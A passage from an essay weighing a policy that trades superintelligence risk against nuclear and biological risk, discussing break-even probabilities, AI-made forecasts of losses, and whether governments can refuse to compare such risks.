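That is a fair question, and it is a good reason for researchers to give AI the same assumed abilities in every scenario. But dropping extinction as the standard would not make the comparison easier. It would bring the severity weight closer to 1, where the trade looks best. Many of the feared disasters are also wars and plagues, which could be counted under either AI risk or nuclear and biological risk.

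Better measurement may eventually help. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause losses of various sizes, from a thousand deaths to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, and their accuracy may indicate how reliable the forecasts of larger losses are. The systems put the chance of the largest loss by 2050 at less than 5% from AI and 8.5% from all causes. Even if all the other causes were nuclear or biological, the trade would reduce the overall chance of such a loss only if the chance from AI were below about 2.8%, and a forecast of "less than 5%" is too imprecise to show whether it is.

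### Refusing to compare

A government that declines to compare the risks must still adopt or reject the policy. If it rejects the policy because nobody knows the probabilities, it acts as if superintelligence risk were above the break-even point. If it adopts the policy because the danger from AI is speculative, it acts as if that risk were below the break-even point. It can do either without believing any particular number.

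Scepticism about numerical estimates does little to settle policy, since critics who share it disagree about what to do. Cremer and Kemp want governments to consider moratoriums on dangerous technologies. The Normal Tech essay rejects restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

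The essay has a stronger argument, based on political legitimacy. A state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want to restrict AI have to justify the estimates. This is a reason to demand more evidence from them, but the trade also imposes a risk on people. A government that adopted it would double everyone's risk from superintelligence, and would need to justify its belief that the original risk was small.

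The authors recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk from AI is negligible. The same reader asked that such policies also help if the risk is high. The trade fails that second condition because the expected harm from it grows in proportion to superintelligence risk. But a government has to say roughly how wide the range is to apply either condition.

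Rejecting a policy can also change the risk. Another reader pointed out that forecasters seldom say what precautions they assume when they estimate AI risk. A forecaster who gives 2% may expect governments to restrict AI, and might give 4% if she expected them to do nothing. In that case, a government that dismissed her estimate as too speculative and let companies carry on would double the AI risk without halving any other risk.
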